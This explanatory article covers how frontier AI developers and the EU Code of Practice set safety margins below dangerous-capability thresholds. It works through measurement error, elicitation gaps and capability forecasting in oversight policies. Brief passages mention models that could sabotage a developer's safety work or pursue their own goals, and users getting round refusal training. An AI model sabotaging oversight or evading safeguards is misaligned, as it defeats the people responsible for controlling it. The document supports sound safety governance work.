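# Setting safety margins below dangerous-capability thresholds when the inputs are uncertain

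## What a margin below a capability threshold is for

Many frontier AI developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose AI models, publish policies that tie stronger precautions to what a model can do. These policies set *capability thresholds*, predefined levels of capability at which the developer judges additional safeguards necessary. The safeguards might be tighter security around the model, monitoring of its use, or a decision not to release it.

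OpenAI has two such levels in its Preparedness Framework, the company's policy on severe risks. As OpenAI's *Updating our Preparedness Framework* puts it, a model at the High level could amplify existing pathways to severe harm, and a model at the Critical level could introduce new ones. For cybersecurity, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) gives the Critical level in more detail. A model reaches it if, with no human intervention, it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws of every severity in many hardened real-world systems. It also qualifies if it can devise and carry out novel attacks on hardened targets from nothing more than a high-level goal. (In August 2026 the company was rewriting the framework, as Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*, so the wording may change.)

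Developers can't directly measure whether a model has reached a dangerous-capability threshold. They run tests and infer the capability from the scores, and each step can go wrong. A developer that waits for the score to reach the threshold will therefore sometimes act too late. The *safety margin* is the distance between the threshold and the lower score at which the developer starts to act. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI calls for its signatories to set one.

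### Why the threshold sits on capability

People ultimately care about harm, so the natural thing to limit would be risk, as other industries do. In US aviation, the probability of a failure that would prevent continued safe flight and landing should not exceed one in a billion per flight-hour. In *Risk thresholds for frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) call this kind of limit on the likelihood and severity of harm a *risk threshold*, and they distinguish it from two other kinds.

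A *compute threshold* is a limit on the computation used to train a model. The EU AI Act classifies general-purpose models trained with more than 10^25 floating-point operations as posing systemic risk. Compute is easy to measure and even to forecast before training starts, but it tracks risk very imperfectly, so Koessler and colleagues would use it only as a first filter for models that deserve a closer look. Capability tracks risk better, though still imperfectly, because harm also depends on how many malicious actors there are, what they can do, and how well society has prepared. But developers can evaluate capability with far less uncertainty than they can estimate risk.

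Risk estimates depend on inputs that are hard to measure. *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds* (Anterola, Ball and colleagues, 2026) calculates the expected yearly harm from one route of attack as the number of attempts, times the probability that an attempt succeeds, times the harm per success. The AI's contribution is the difference between that product with the model and without it. For cybercrime, even the harm without the model is uncertain. The paper's anchor estimate of worldwide damage is about $500 billion a year, with a 90 percent interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion, while the losses reported to the FBI in 2024 came to $16.6 billion. Koessler and colleagues add that there are few past incidents to learn from, and that the relevant knowledge is split, since companies know their models and governments know the adversaries. A company that needs a low risk estimate before it can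 release a product also has an incentive to produce one, and these uncertainties give it plenty of room to do so.

They recommend that developers define risk thresholds, use them to help decide where to set capability thresholds, and then rely mainly on the capability thresholds when making decisions. The last step matches industry practice, since *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) describes capability thresholds as the most common approach in developers' safety frameworks. The link between capability thresholds and risk is weaker in practice. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) faults OpenAI for defining severe harm (thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage) without explicitly connecting its capability thresholds to that definition.

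A margin is measured from the threshold, so it also depends on how precisely the threshold is worded. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (2026) says that company thresholds often don't specify whether a model must be "able to automate attacks on hardened targets" when used by a novice or by an expert. Anterola and colleagues point out that OpenAI defines its cyber thresholds by what the model can do, whereas Google DeepMind defines its own by the additional harm to expect, so the same model could count as High at OpenAI without triggering any threshold at Google DeepMind. If two careful readers would place a threshold twenty points apart on a test, there is no point in arguing over a five-point margin.

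### The indicator is a stand-in

A developer can't directly measure a model's "ability to breach hardened real-world systems" without breaching some. It instead measures an *indicator*, a quantity used to estimate where the model is relative to the threshold. Common indicators include benchmark scores and the time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate.

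Indicators are weaker evidence of capability than they appear. In *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) describe a model that answers 60% of the cybersecurity questions in a standard set. We can expect it to score about the same on further questions from that set, but real attackers don't draw their tasks from the set, and a model may do much better in an open setting where it can try approaches that the evaluators never thought of.

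Perplexity shows how poorly an indicator can track what it stands for. It measures how well a model predicts the next fragment of a text, and lower is better. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist proposed it as a metric for comparing models across companies and informing shared safety standards (Pachocki (2026), in *Perplexity and Intelligence*). Mint's *What is perplexity metric* lists the weaknesses he acknowledged: perplexity corresponds to no task that anyone cares about, and chain-of-thought reasoning, where a model works through a problem in writing before it answers, drastically increases capability without changing perplexity. A model could therefore become far more dangerous without crossing a threshold based on perplexity alone.

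### Notation, and a score that is below the threshold

Let X stand for the inputs, which include the measured indicator and whatever else bears on the model's capability and is uncertain. The *predictive model* f is the formula or simulation that turns those inputs into a predicted capability (or, in some applications, a predicted level of harm):

Y = f(X)

T is the capability threshold, expressed on the same scale as Y. Since the inputs are uncertain, Y is a range of values with probabilities attached, and the quantity of interest is the *exceedance probability* P(Y > T), the probability that the true or future capability lies above the threshold. The margin is m, and the *action line* is

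A = T − m

The developer compares the measured value with A. At or above A, it acts as if the model had reached T.

Suppose a developer has set T at 60% on a hacking benchmark of 150 tasks, and its new model solves 54%, six points below the threshold. A model with a true success rate of 54% would score differently from test to test. If the tasks are independent, the standard deviation of its score is the square root of 0.54 × 0.46 / 150, or about 4 points. The simplest predictive model adds a normally distributed error with that standard deviation to the measured score. Six points is about 1.5 standard deviations, and a normal variable lands more than 1.5 standard deviations above its mean about 7% of the time. So the exceedance probability is about 7%, before accounting for any uncertainty beyond the sampling error of a finite test.

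### Three reasons to leave a gap

That luck is measurement error. Of the reasons for a margin, it is the easiest to handle. It can push the score up or down, and evaluators can use statistics to estimate its size.

A harder problem is the *elicitation gap*, the difference between what a model showed in testing and what it can do with better prompting, tools or fine-tuning (further training on a narrow task). Barnett and Thiergart give the example of CyberSecEval 2, a benchmark on which GPT-4 Turbo at first exploited only 5% of buffer overflows, a class of software flaws. Project Naptime later gave the same model better scaffolding (software that supplies a model with tools and structures its work), and it exploited 71% on a single attempt and 100% when allowed several. No error bar computed from the original test would have included 71%. A test result is a lower bound, because a success proves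 that the model has the ability, while a failure may only mean that the testers didn't find the right approach. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025) applies the same condition to its own evaluations, which can measure when a model reaches a threshold only if the testers have done enough to draw out its capabilities.

The margin also has to allow for growth in capability before the next test. Developers test at intervals, and between tests a model may get more training or better tools, so a result that was comfortably below the threshold may no longer be a few months later.

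The hacking benchmark shows how these affect the same score of 54. The values for the elicitation gap and growth rate are invented, and the calculation assumes the errors are independent and normally distributed.

| What the predictive model includes | Centre of Y | Standard deviation | P(Y > 60) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Measurement error | 54 | 4 | 7% |
| Also an elicitation gap of 4 points on average, give or take 3 | 58 | 5 | 34% |
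| Also 3 points of growth before the next test | 61 | 5 | 58% |

A model that "scored below the threshold" is, on these assumptions, more likely than not to be above it before anyone tests it again.

Barnett and Thiergart would object to the middle row. They think testers have no principled way to tell whether they have drawn out everything a model can do, so evaluations can't supply an upper bound. Developers know that their protections must go beyond the demonstrated capability, but not how far. Barnett and Thiergart are also doubtful about growth. Safety frameworks rely on what some call a "safety buffer", the stretch of development between the first warning signs and the dangerous capability. If that stretch is shorter than expected, a model can become dangerous between two scheduled tests, but a wider margin or more frequent testing would help. If the dangerous capability arrives together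 with its warning signs, no margin helps, because no earlier test would have given a lower reading to act on.

This seems right up to a point. The "4 points, give or take 3" can't come from the test itself. It has to come from other evidence, such as the gaps that better elicitation uncovered in earlier models, and it is unclear whether those gaps are a guide to the next model. But a developer that compares the raw score with T without estimating the gap is in effect assuming that the gap is zero. The problem is somewhat smaller for misuse than for a model acting on its own, because misuse depends on what human attackers can get the model to do. Evaluators can get a head start on those attackers by testing versions of the model that have had no safety training, or by fine-tuning it for the dangerous skill. They keep that head start only as long as nobody steals the model's weights (its trained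 parameters).

### Ignorance and chance

Risk analysts distinguish two kinds of uncertainty, and whether more testing can shrink the margin depends on the kind. *Epistemic uncertainty* comes from lack of knowledge, so more evidence could reduce it. GPT-4 Turbo's elicitation gap was epistemic because the model could exploit those buffer overflows all along, but nobody knew until somebody built the right tools.

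*Aleatory variability* is variation from chance that remains even when all the parameters are known. Suppose a developer knows that its model breaks into a certain type of system in 30% of attempts. No further study of the model will show whether the next attempt will succeed. The developer can calculate that ten independent attempts have a 97% chance of producing at least one success, but it can't predict which attempts will succeed.

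The two are easy to confuse in a benchmark score. Chance decides which tasks the model happens to solve, but the resulting doubt about its true success rate is epistemic, because a longer test reduces it. With 600 tasks instead of 150, the standard deviation falls from 4 points to 2, and the 7% in the top row of the table falls to about 0.1%. But when the calculation includes the elicitation gap, the longer test only lowers the figure from 34% to 29%. Most of the remaining doubt is about the size of that gap, which more tasks of the same sort wouldn't reduce, so the money would be better spent on trying harder to elicit the capability.

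An exceedance probability of 34% therefore expresses the developer's uncertainty about whether the model is over the threshold. It doesn't mean that the model is dangerous a third of the time, since the model is either over the threshold or not. When Y is a quantity of harm, such as the number of successful attacks in a year, its distribution reflects chance as well as the developer's lack of knowledge.

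### Two ways to be wrong

Wherever the action line sits, a developer may treat a dangerous model as safe (a false negative) or restrict a harmless one (a false positive). Lowering the line makes false negatives rarer and false positives more common. People will disagree about the right balance. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026) makes the same point about the thresholds that trigger an audit, where some parties would rather accept needless audits and others would rather accept missed dangers.

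Koessler and colleagues treat the balance as an unavoidable value judgement. Concern about harm lowers the threshold and creates what they call a "margin of safety", which they think should be larger the more consequential and irreversible the harm. They are writing about risk thresholds, but the same reasoning applies to capability thresholds. Some regulators already weigh large harms more than proportionally. In the Dutch nuclear industry, for example, an accident that kills ten times as many people has to be a hundred times less likely.

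Suppose missing a dangerous model causes a loss of L, restricting a harmless one causes a loss of C, and p is the exceedance probability. Restricting the model gives the smaller loss on average when pL is greater than (1 − p)C, or equivalently when p is greater than C / (C + L). The developer should therefore act once p passes 50% if the two losses are equal, and once it passes 5% if L is nineteen times C. In the hacking example, with all three reasons for a gap included, a 5% limit puts the action line at about 45, fifteen points under the threshold. Nobody knows L precisely for a catastrophe. The developer also bears most of C while others bear most of L, which is one reason Koessler and colleagues would rather have regulators define the acceptable level of risk.

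Restricting a model too early delays work and uses extra computing power. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced that it could not rule out Critical cyber capability in its unreleased model Astra, and that it was pausing internal work on Astra that did not meet stricter security controls. According to Constantin, the new monitoring alone added a computing overhead of about 20%. After further tests, the company concluded on 1 September, in *Path to Astra*, that the model did meet the Critical threshold, so it had been right to act early. But the August announcement gave no score, probability or distance from the threshold, so nobody outside the company could tell whether "cannot rule out" meant a 5% chance or a 50% one.

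## What rules and company policies ask of the margin

OpenAI must give European regulators more detail than it gave in its August announcement. It has signed the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI, which requires signatories to explain the safety margin behind a decision to release one of the most advanced models.

### The EU Code of Practice

The Code is voluntary, and developers that sign it can show compliance with the EU AI Act by following it instead of having to prove compliance some other way. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI among the signatories, but not Meta. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, which is the one that deals with margins. According to METR, a non-profit that evaluates frontier AI models, compliance was due from August 2025, and the Commission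 was due to start enforcement in August 2026.

The margin appears in Measure 4.1 of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025). For each risk, signatories define "systemic risk tiers", which are capability thresholds under another name. The tiers have to be measurable, and at least one has to lie above what the model has reached. Signatories then decide whether the risk is acceptable, allowing for a safety margin that is appropriate for the risk and takes into account limitations, changes and uncertainties in:

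- the sources of risk, such as capability improvements after the assessment
- the assessments, such as under-elicitation or the historical accuracy of similar assessments
- the mitigations, which somebody might circumvent, deactivate or subvert

The first two cover the growth and the elicitation gap in the hacking example. The third has no counterpart there, and its connection to a margin below a capability threshold is less obvious. Suppose a developer adds stronger safeguards from 60% upwards because it assumes that refusal training (teaching the model to decline dangerous requests) is enough for weaker models. If users find a prompt that gets round the refusals, a model at 55% may already be too dangerous to release with refusal training alone. Uncertainty about a safeguard therefore makes it less certain where T should be, and the developer can allow for this by acting earlier. If T in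 the hacking example has a standard deviation of 3 points, the action line for a 5% limit drops from about 45 to about 43.

Measure 4.1 sets neither a size for the margin nor a method for calculating it. The margin may not be a number at all, since Measure 3.4 lets signatories express their risk estimates in words such as "moderate" or "critical". A developer that uses words can still leave a margin, for instance by treating every risk as one grade worse than estimated, but it would be hard to check whether one grade is enough. The closest Measure 4.1 comes to a method is its reference to the historical accuracy of similar assessments. A developer could record how far its earlier tests fell short of what people later got out of the same models. That record would give it some evidence for an estimate of the elicitation gap, such as the "4 points, give or take 3" invented for the hacking example.

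Before a model goes on the market, the developer must send the EU's AI Office a report. Under Measure 7.2, the report must justify accepting the risks, with details of the safety margins, and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. For a margin, those conditions would presumably include faster capability growth than the developer assumed, or a new elicitation technique. Confidentiality rules cover what developers send to the AI Office, so the public may never see the margin.

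Under Measure 1.1, signatories forecast longer-term growth by estimating when they will have a model above the highest tier that any of their models has reached. They may give a time range or a probability distribution, though the Code requires neither, and they must state their assumptions and uncertainties. A distribution would be more useful for setting a margin, because it includes the probability of crossing the threshold before the next test. If a developer estimates a 10% chance of crossing within four months and a 50% chance within ten, and its next test is six months away, the chance of crossing before that test is between 10% and 50%. These forecasts can also oblige a developer to act, because Measure 4.2 requires action if the developer can reasonably foresee that a risk will soon stop being acceptable, even if it is acceptable today.

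The Code may become more specific. On the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter* page, the experts who led the drafting recommend regular reviews, for example every two years, and ask the AI Office to keep issuing guidance on how to comply. Signatories also commit to a "state-of-the-art" framework, so if a few developers started calculating their margins, the rest might find it harder to defend margins chosen by intuition.

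### METR's example wording

METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025) shows what a framework based on the Code might look like. METR wrote it from the perspective of a hypothetical developer and put it in the public domain. It isn't a recommendation, and in the November 2025 version METR states that it doesn't believe the framework reduces risks to acceptable levels.

The draft's passage on margins follows the Code closely, with the developer promising a margin for each risk that accounts for uncertainty in the same three areas. METR suggests that the allowance for under-elicitation could be based on "historical precedent", and it gives the probability of circumvention as an example of uncertainty about the safeguards. A developer could estimate both, but the draft has no formula for turning them into a margin. A company could adopt the whole passage without deciding how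 far below any tier it would act.

METR is more definite about when to test. The hypothetical developer runs lighter tests each time *effective compute*, which is training compute adjusted for algorithmic improvements, doubles. A doubling could come from twice as much computation, or from an algorithm that gets the same result with half as much. The developer also tests after each phase of post-training, and before giving the model new tools or giving new teams access to it. Testing at each doubling limits how much a model can improve during training without anyone checking, so the part of the margin that covers growth can be smaller, though the interval doesn't determine how far below a tier the developer should act.

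METR leaves some of the hardest parts blank. The developer has to justify the testing intervals and estimate the 10th, 50th and 90th percentiles for the time until it passes the next tier.

One tier in the draft covers models that could sabotage the developer's own safety work. A model can reach it in several ways, including an 80% time horizon of more than eight hours on software tasks that require a lot of context, or evidence that time horizons no longer predict what models can do autonomously. The second criterion addresses a problem that no margin can solve, which is that when an indicator stops tracking the capability, the developer usually just goes on getting low readings. It requires the developer to treat the indicator's failure as if the model had reached the tier.

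### Anthropic's six-fold buffer

Anthropic's policy once contained a number. Version 1.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy (Anthropic, 2023) sorted models into AI Safety Levels, each with its own dangerous capabilities and required safeguards. The company promised to test for warning signs of the next level and to pause training before a model's capabilities outstripped the measures for containing it.

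The definition of the next level, ASL-3, contained part of the allowance for elicitation. A model counted as ASL-3 if it already had the dangerous capabilities, or if it would have them after further work costing less than 1% of the total training cost. That work could include fine-tuning, better prompting or new tools. A developer using this definition therefore has to consider what a modest extra effort would achieve beyond the first test score.

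Version 1.0 also came with a "6x scaling buffer" and a three-month interval between evaluations, as Anthropic (2026) recalls on the page where it logs changes to the policy. A buffer of this kind is a margin in effective compute. The evaluations should raise the alarm while the model is still a factor of six short of the next level. If T is the effective compute at which a model would reach that level, then the action line is T/6, and on a logarithmic scale this has the familiar form

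log A = log T − log 6

The buffer has to be wider than the testing interval. Suppose a model passes a test just below the action line, with a sixth of the effective compute that would take it to the threshold. If the next test comes after a four-fold increase, the model will by then have two thirds of that compute. The developer has a factor of 1.5 left in which to run the tests and respond. With METR's two-fold interval it would have a factor of three left, and with a six-fold interval it would have nothing. (Whether six is large enough in the first place depends on how well the developer can predict capability from compute.)

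In October 2024 Anthropic replaced this policy with version 2.0 and reported how well it had followed the old one. It had finished the latest evaluations three days late. Some had lacked basic elicitation techniques, such as letting the model reason in writing or taking the best of several attempts. In one domain, which the company didn't name, it had not explicitly designed the evaluations to establish the six-fold buffer. It couldn't make confident predictions about the buffer with its techniques, so it had relied on empirical observations and rough predictions. Anthropic judged that all of this posed minimal risk. For the buffer, its reason was that capabilities were improving fairly smoothly with scale, though it added that quantitative predictions might become necessary later.

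Three days hardly matter, but the problem with the buffer is more serious, because to know that a model is a factor of six short of a threshold, a developer has to be able to predict how the model would perform with six times the effective compute. Anthropic put a number in its policy before it had a predictive model that could support that number.

Under version 2.0, either a four-fold increase in effective compute or the passage of time triggered a new full assessment. Anthropic lengthened the time interval from three months to six to avoid rushed, lower-quality elicitation. That is a reasonable motive, but a longer interval also gives the model more time to improve. In the hacking example, the model was expected to gain 3 points before the next test. If it gains 6 points over an interval twice as long, the probability that it passes the threshold untested rises from 58% to 79%. If the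 extra time allowed the testers to improve elicitation and reduce the remaining gap from 4 points, give or take 3, to 1 point, give or take 1, the probability would fall back to about 60%. So in this example the longer interval leaves the risk roughly unchanged only if the testers use the time to close most of the gap.

Anthropic rewrote the policy again in February 2026. *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the AI governance research centre GovAI, describes the original commitment to pause if the company couldn't put adequate safeguards in place before the next level. In version 3.1, by contrast, Anthropic says it remains free to pause even where the policy doesn't require it.

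The new policy introduced Risk Reports, which are meant to quantify risk across all of the company's deployed models. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which had reached version 3.4 by July, has rules for the timing, contents and external review of these reports. Their risk estimates are subject to the uncertainty that led Koessler and colleagues to prefer capability thresholds. Comparing a single best estimate with the level of risk the company considers acceptable would leave no margin, but a Risk Report could still support one if it gave a range for the risk and compared the upper end with that level.

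The policy still has capability thresholds, but they have changed. Version 3.3 revised the one for novel chemical and biological weapons. Version 3.1 clarified the one for AI research, because readers had noticed that "doubling the rate of progress" could mean two things. Anthropic meant doubling the overall pace at which AI capabilities advance, not doubling researchers' productivity. METR's draft has a similar-looking tier for models that speed up machine learning researchers more than two-fold, but it defines this by the effect of doubling the speed of the company's researchers. Computing power also limits progress, so researchers who work twice as fast probably don't double the overall pace. A model could therefore reach METR's tier well before Anthropic's threshold. Between August and November 2025, METR also raised the other test for this tier from 8-hour to 40-hour projects.

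### Alert thresholds and "cannot rule out"

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses *alert thresholds*, which are very similar to action lines. Each early-warning evaluation has one, and a score above it means that a model might reach a "critical capability level", the company's term for a capability threshold, before the next round of evaluations. The gap between the alert threshold and the critical level is a margin for capability growth between rounds, so its size depends on how often the company tests.

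Developers can also build a margin into the rule for classifying a model, by acting whenever they can't rule out that it has reached a threshold. OpenAI did this with Astra in August 2026. METR notes in its draft framework that Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind had each done something similar for biological risk, with Claude Opus 4, ChatGPT Agent and Gemini 2.5 Deep Think respectively. Each company put the corresponding safeguards in place after deciding that its model *may* have reached the relevant threshold.

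Anthropic took a partial version of this step with Claude Opus 4.6 in February 2026. It determined that the model did not cross its threshold for AI research, but admitted that ruling this out with confidence was becoming harder and required more subjective judgement than it would like. If the model had crossed the threshold, Anthropic would have had to write a case identifying the main risks from the model pursuing its own goals and explaining how the company had mitigated them. Anthropic published a report on the risk of sabotage by Opus 4.6 anyway. It had promised one for every future model clearly more capable than Opus 4.5, to avoid relying solely on its judgement about the threshold.

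An alert threshold is a fixed score, so it doesn't change when the evidence gets worse. Under a "cannot rule out" rule, the margin widens as the developer becomes less certain. This is good because a developer that has to rule danger out has a reason to test well. If it had to act only on proof of danger, it would benefit from weak tests, because they rarely prove anything.

Nobody can completely rule out a dangerous capability. If Barnett and Thiergart are right that evaluations can't give an upper bound on capability, then under a strict reading of the rule, developers would have to treat almost every new model as dangerous. They don't, so they must be accepting some probability of being wrong. The size of that probability greatly affects the score at which they act. In the hacking example, with all three reasons for a gap included, a developer that considers the danger ruled out once the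 exceedance probability is below 20% would act at a score of about 49, while one that requires a probability below 1% would act at about 41.

Precautionary decisions can also become thresholds for other developers. METR's draft defines its tier for biological and chemical weapons partly by reference to the three models. Any model with similar scores on the relevant benchmarks counts as having reached the tier unless later evidence, such as a laboratory study of how much models help novices, shows otherwise. Because developers had classified those three models out of caution, a company that adopted this tier and then subtracted a full margin would be allowing for some of the same uncertainty twice. The company might want to do that, given the harm at stake, but it should do so knowingly.

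### What reviews of the frameworks find

METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* compares twelve company policies, nine of which set capability thresholds. The other three have no capability threshold from which to measure a margin. Few of the nine have a numerical scale. METR notes that xAI and Magic, unlike most of the others, rely heavily on quantitative benchmarks. A developer that only describes its threshold in words has to choose an indicator and a score before it can say how far below the threshold it will act.

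Timing explains some of this vagueness. The Future of Life Institute (2025) compares company frameworks with the Code, which was published on 10 July 2025. Two of the versions it uses are older, OpenAI's from April 2025 and Anthropic's from May, so neither company could have been responding to the final wording of Measure 4.1. Company frameworks have also influenced regulation. GovAI describes them as a foundation for regulation in California, New York and the EU, and regulators who drew on them would have found few numbers to use.

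A margin also needs a justified threshold. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* found no explicit link between OpenAI's capability thresholds and its definition of severe harm. Without such a link, a company could calculate its margin perfectly and still not know whether its action line was low enough to prevent the harm.

Unlike these comparisons, Anthropic's review of its own first year covered whether the company's tests could establish the margin its policy promised. In one domain, they could not. Outside reviewers who have only the published framework can't tell whether a company's tests can establish the margin it promises. The AI Office is in a better position because the reports it receives must include the evaluation results and describe how the developer elicited the model's capabilities.

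## Choosing the predictive model and listing its uncertain inputs

Developers need a predictive model to calculate a safety margin, and Anthropic's six-fold buffer failed because it wasn't based on one. Such a model can predict capability from effective compute or from the trend over time, and it can also predict the harm that a capable AI system would cause. The choice of model determines which uncertain inputs the margin depends on.

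### Capability as a function of effective compute

Raw training compute misses a lot. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* points out that better data, optimisation techniques and new architectures can all make a model more capable without any extra computation. Effective compute allows for this with a multiplier. Whitfill, Snodin and Becker (2025), in *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns*, write it as AC, where C is training compute and A is the algorithmic multiplier. They take the time horizon Y to be some function F of the product, and if F is a power law, the logarithms form a straight line:

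log Y = α + γ log A + γ log C

The elasticity γ is roughly the percentage by which the horizon grows when effective compute grows by 1%. Whitfill and colleagues estimated it at about 0.45 using two families of open models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Each family comes in several sizes that share nearly the same algorithms, so A stays fixed while C varies. After allowing each model family and benchmark its own starting level, a single slope for both families explained 91% of the remaining variation. That share rose to 95% when they corrected for inefficient ratios of training data to model size.

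With this elasticity, Anthropic's six-fold buffer in effective compute changes the horizon by a factor of 6^0.45, or about 2.2. If the threshold is 40 hours, a model with one-sixth of the effective compute needed to reach it would have a horizon of about 18 hours. But the evidence comes from only two model families, and the Qwen horizons are inferred from other benchmarks. The curve also levels off somewhat at the top, so the formula has the least support in the range where a frontier developer would use it.

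Benchmark scores can't rise above 100%, so forecasters usually fit them with an S-shaped curve (a sigmoid) instead of a power law. *Prescriptive Scaling Reveals the Evolution of Language Model Capabilities* (2026) fits one to the performance attainable after post-training at each level of pre-training compute. Attainable performance is more useful than average performance for setting a margin, because it already accounts for some of the elicitation that an ordinary model lacks. The curve had a calibration error of 2.2% on data outside the range used for fitting, and it stayed comparatively stable over time for four of the six tasks.

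Developers can also fit a curve to the results of smaller models and use it to predict those of a larger one. *Pretraining Scaling Laws for Generative Evaluations of Language Models* (2025) reports some success with this, but the parameters of its compute law stabilized only within the last 1.5 to 2.5 orders of magnitude of training compute. A fit that relies on much smaller models could therefore have the wrong parameters.

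A developer knows its own training compute, but algorithmic efficiency (A) is much harder to estimate. Whitfill and colleagues estimate that algorithmic progress multiplies effective compute by about 3.5 a year, with a 95% interval of roughly 2 to 37. Compute-based forecasts also tend to omit gains made after pre-training, such as those from training a model to reason or giving it more compute when it answers.

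Forecasters can avoid some of these problems by using "observational" scaling laws, which replace compute with the model's scores on other benchmarks. *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) explains that these laws summarise the scores as a few underlying capabilities, then use those to predict performance on a new task. They are more accurate than laws based on compute or model size. But they require first testing the model or others from its family, so they are better at estimating a missing test result than at predicting how much a model will improve by the next test.

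### Capability as a trend over time

A trend model leaves out the causes of progress and uses only dates. If horizons grow exponentially, they have a constant doubling time D, and a horizon of H0 today becomes

H = H0 × 2^(t/D)

after a time t. The formula needs horizon measurements for a series of past models. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* describes how the organisation gets each one: it estimates how long skilled people take over each task, has the model attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve of success against human time. Nguyen and Fithian (2026), in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*, write the curve as

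log(p / (1 − p)) = α − β log2(s)

where p is the probability that the model completes a task that takes a person time s. (This α has nothing to do with the one in the compute formula.) Success and failure are equally likely when the right-hand side is zero, so the 50% horizon is 2^(α/β).

A model's release date could predict its capabilities better than compute does, because the date stands in for both compute and algorithms, which have been improving together. In *Forecasting Frontier Language Model Agent Capabilities*, Pimpale, Højmark and colleagues (2025) compared the two predictors using a pool of 38 models. They fitted curves to older models and predicted newer frontier models' scores on six benchmarks. They also tried predicting a general measure of ability with a straight line, then converting it into a benchmark score with an S-curve. The measures they used were the Elo rating, which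 comes from people choosing between two models' answers, and a single score that combines results from several benchmarks.

| Route to the benchmark score | Error from compute | Error from release date |
|---|---|---|
| Direct | 11.9 points | 12.5 points |
| Through Elo | 19.7 points | 9.5 points |
| Through the combined score | 10.5 points | 8.2 points |

These are root-mean-square errors in percentage points. The errors of the direct predictions are too similar to tell apart, so dates have a clear advantage only with the intermediate step. Even the smallest error is about twice the 4-point sampling error in the hacking example. Because there are few frontier models, some test periods lasted only two months, so the results are weak evidence of how accurate forecasts a year ahead would be.

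In November 2025, METR measured the time horizon of OpenAI's GPT-5.1-Codex-Max at 2 hours 42 minutes, which provided a small forward test of the predictive model. The result lay between the predictions from a seven-month doubling time and a four-month one, and within the uncertainty of both. Those doubling times multiply the horizon by 1.35 and 1.68 over three months, and by 3.3 and 8 over a year. A developer can therefore tolerate quite a lot of doubt about the doubling time, D, if it tests every quarter, but not if it tests once a year.

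Trend extrapolation assumes continuity and cannot predict breakthroughs or plateaus, according to *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026). Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, argue that the horizon data supported a plateau at least as well as exponential growth. They fitted a sigmoid to the frontier models up to November 2025 and found that it had passed its inflection point, where growth stops accelerating, in June 2025. Its mean squared error was 27, against 340 for the exponential. The two aren't directly comparable, as they acknowledge, because they fitted the sigmoid to the horizons themselves and the exponential to their logarithms.

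A sigmoid reaches half its ceiling at the inflection point. GPT-5 had a horizon of 2 hours 17 minutes in August 2025, two months after that point, so the ceiling must be below about five hours. But by May 2026 METR put Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more, so the plateau didn't arrive on that schedule. Ge and colleagues had said they were only showing how fragile existing forecasts were, not offering a rigorous one of their own. They have a point about that fragility, and METR gives a related reason for not fitting a logistic curve, which is that small changes in the data can produce very different ceilings while growth still looks exponential.

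A developer that assumes exponential growth will act too early if growth slows down and too late if it speeds up. Acting too late is the worse error for a safety margin, so a possible slowdown is hardly a reason to widen the margin. A slowdown could still matter a lot for long-range planning. Whitfill and colleagues calculate that if OpenAI's compute grows only as fast as the company itself projected, a one-month time horizon arrives in 2033 instead of 2029.

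The scale is also uneven. Nguyen and Fithian reanalysed 228 of METR's tasks and found that difficulty for AI hardly rises between tasks that take people 2 minutes and tasks that take 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, though both are ten-fold increases. Outside that range the relationship is close to a straight line, so a doubling time summarises progress in today's models better than it did for early ones. The human times are also uncertain, and for 29% of the tasks they are an expert's estimate because there were no valid timings.

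A developer could use a different indicator with the same kind of trend. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) combines many benchmarks into one index, on which frontier models gained about 0.55 units a year, roughly the gap between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. A combined index helps when individual tests become too easy, but a threshold of 4 units is harder to interpret than a threshold of a 40-hour task.

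### From capability to harm

None of these formulas can tell a developer whether 40 hours is dangerous. Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025), in *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, object to treating capability scores as if they measured risk. In their view the scores are inputs to a risk model, which should lay out the causal steps from a hazard to a harm and estimate the likelihood and severity of each path. For a misuse scenario with k steps, a simple version is

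expected harm = N × p1 × p2 × … × pk × L

where N is the number of attempts, each p is the probability of getting through one step given success so far, and L is the harm if every step succeeds. The developer adds up the scenarios. This is the calculation from Anterola and colleagues with the probability of success split into steps, and the AI's capability enters through the steps that it makes easier.

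The data requirements are much heavier. There are few past incidents from which to estimate N, L or the probabilities, so analysts ask experts, and Touzet and colleagues recommend structured methods that check how well calibrated the experts are. A causal model can show which step holds attackers back, and therefore which capability is worth testing. (Published models of cyber attacks are detailed enough to deserve their own case.)

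The model's predictions of total harm are harder to trust, because nobody can test them against catastrophes that haven't happened and the model leaves out any route to harm that its builders didn't think of. Dependence between the steps can also change the answer greatly. If an attacker has an even chance at each of five independent steps, about 3% of attempts succeed, but if a single skill decides all five, so that anyone who passes the first passes the rest, 50% succeed.

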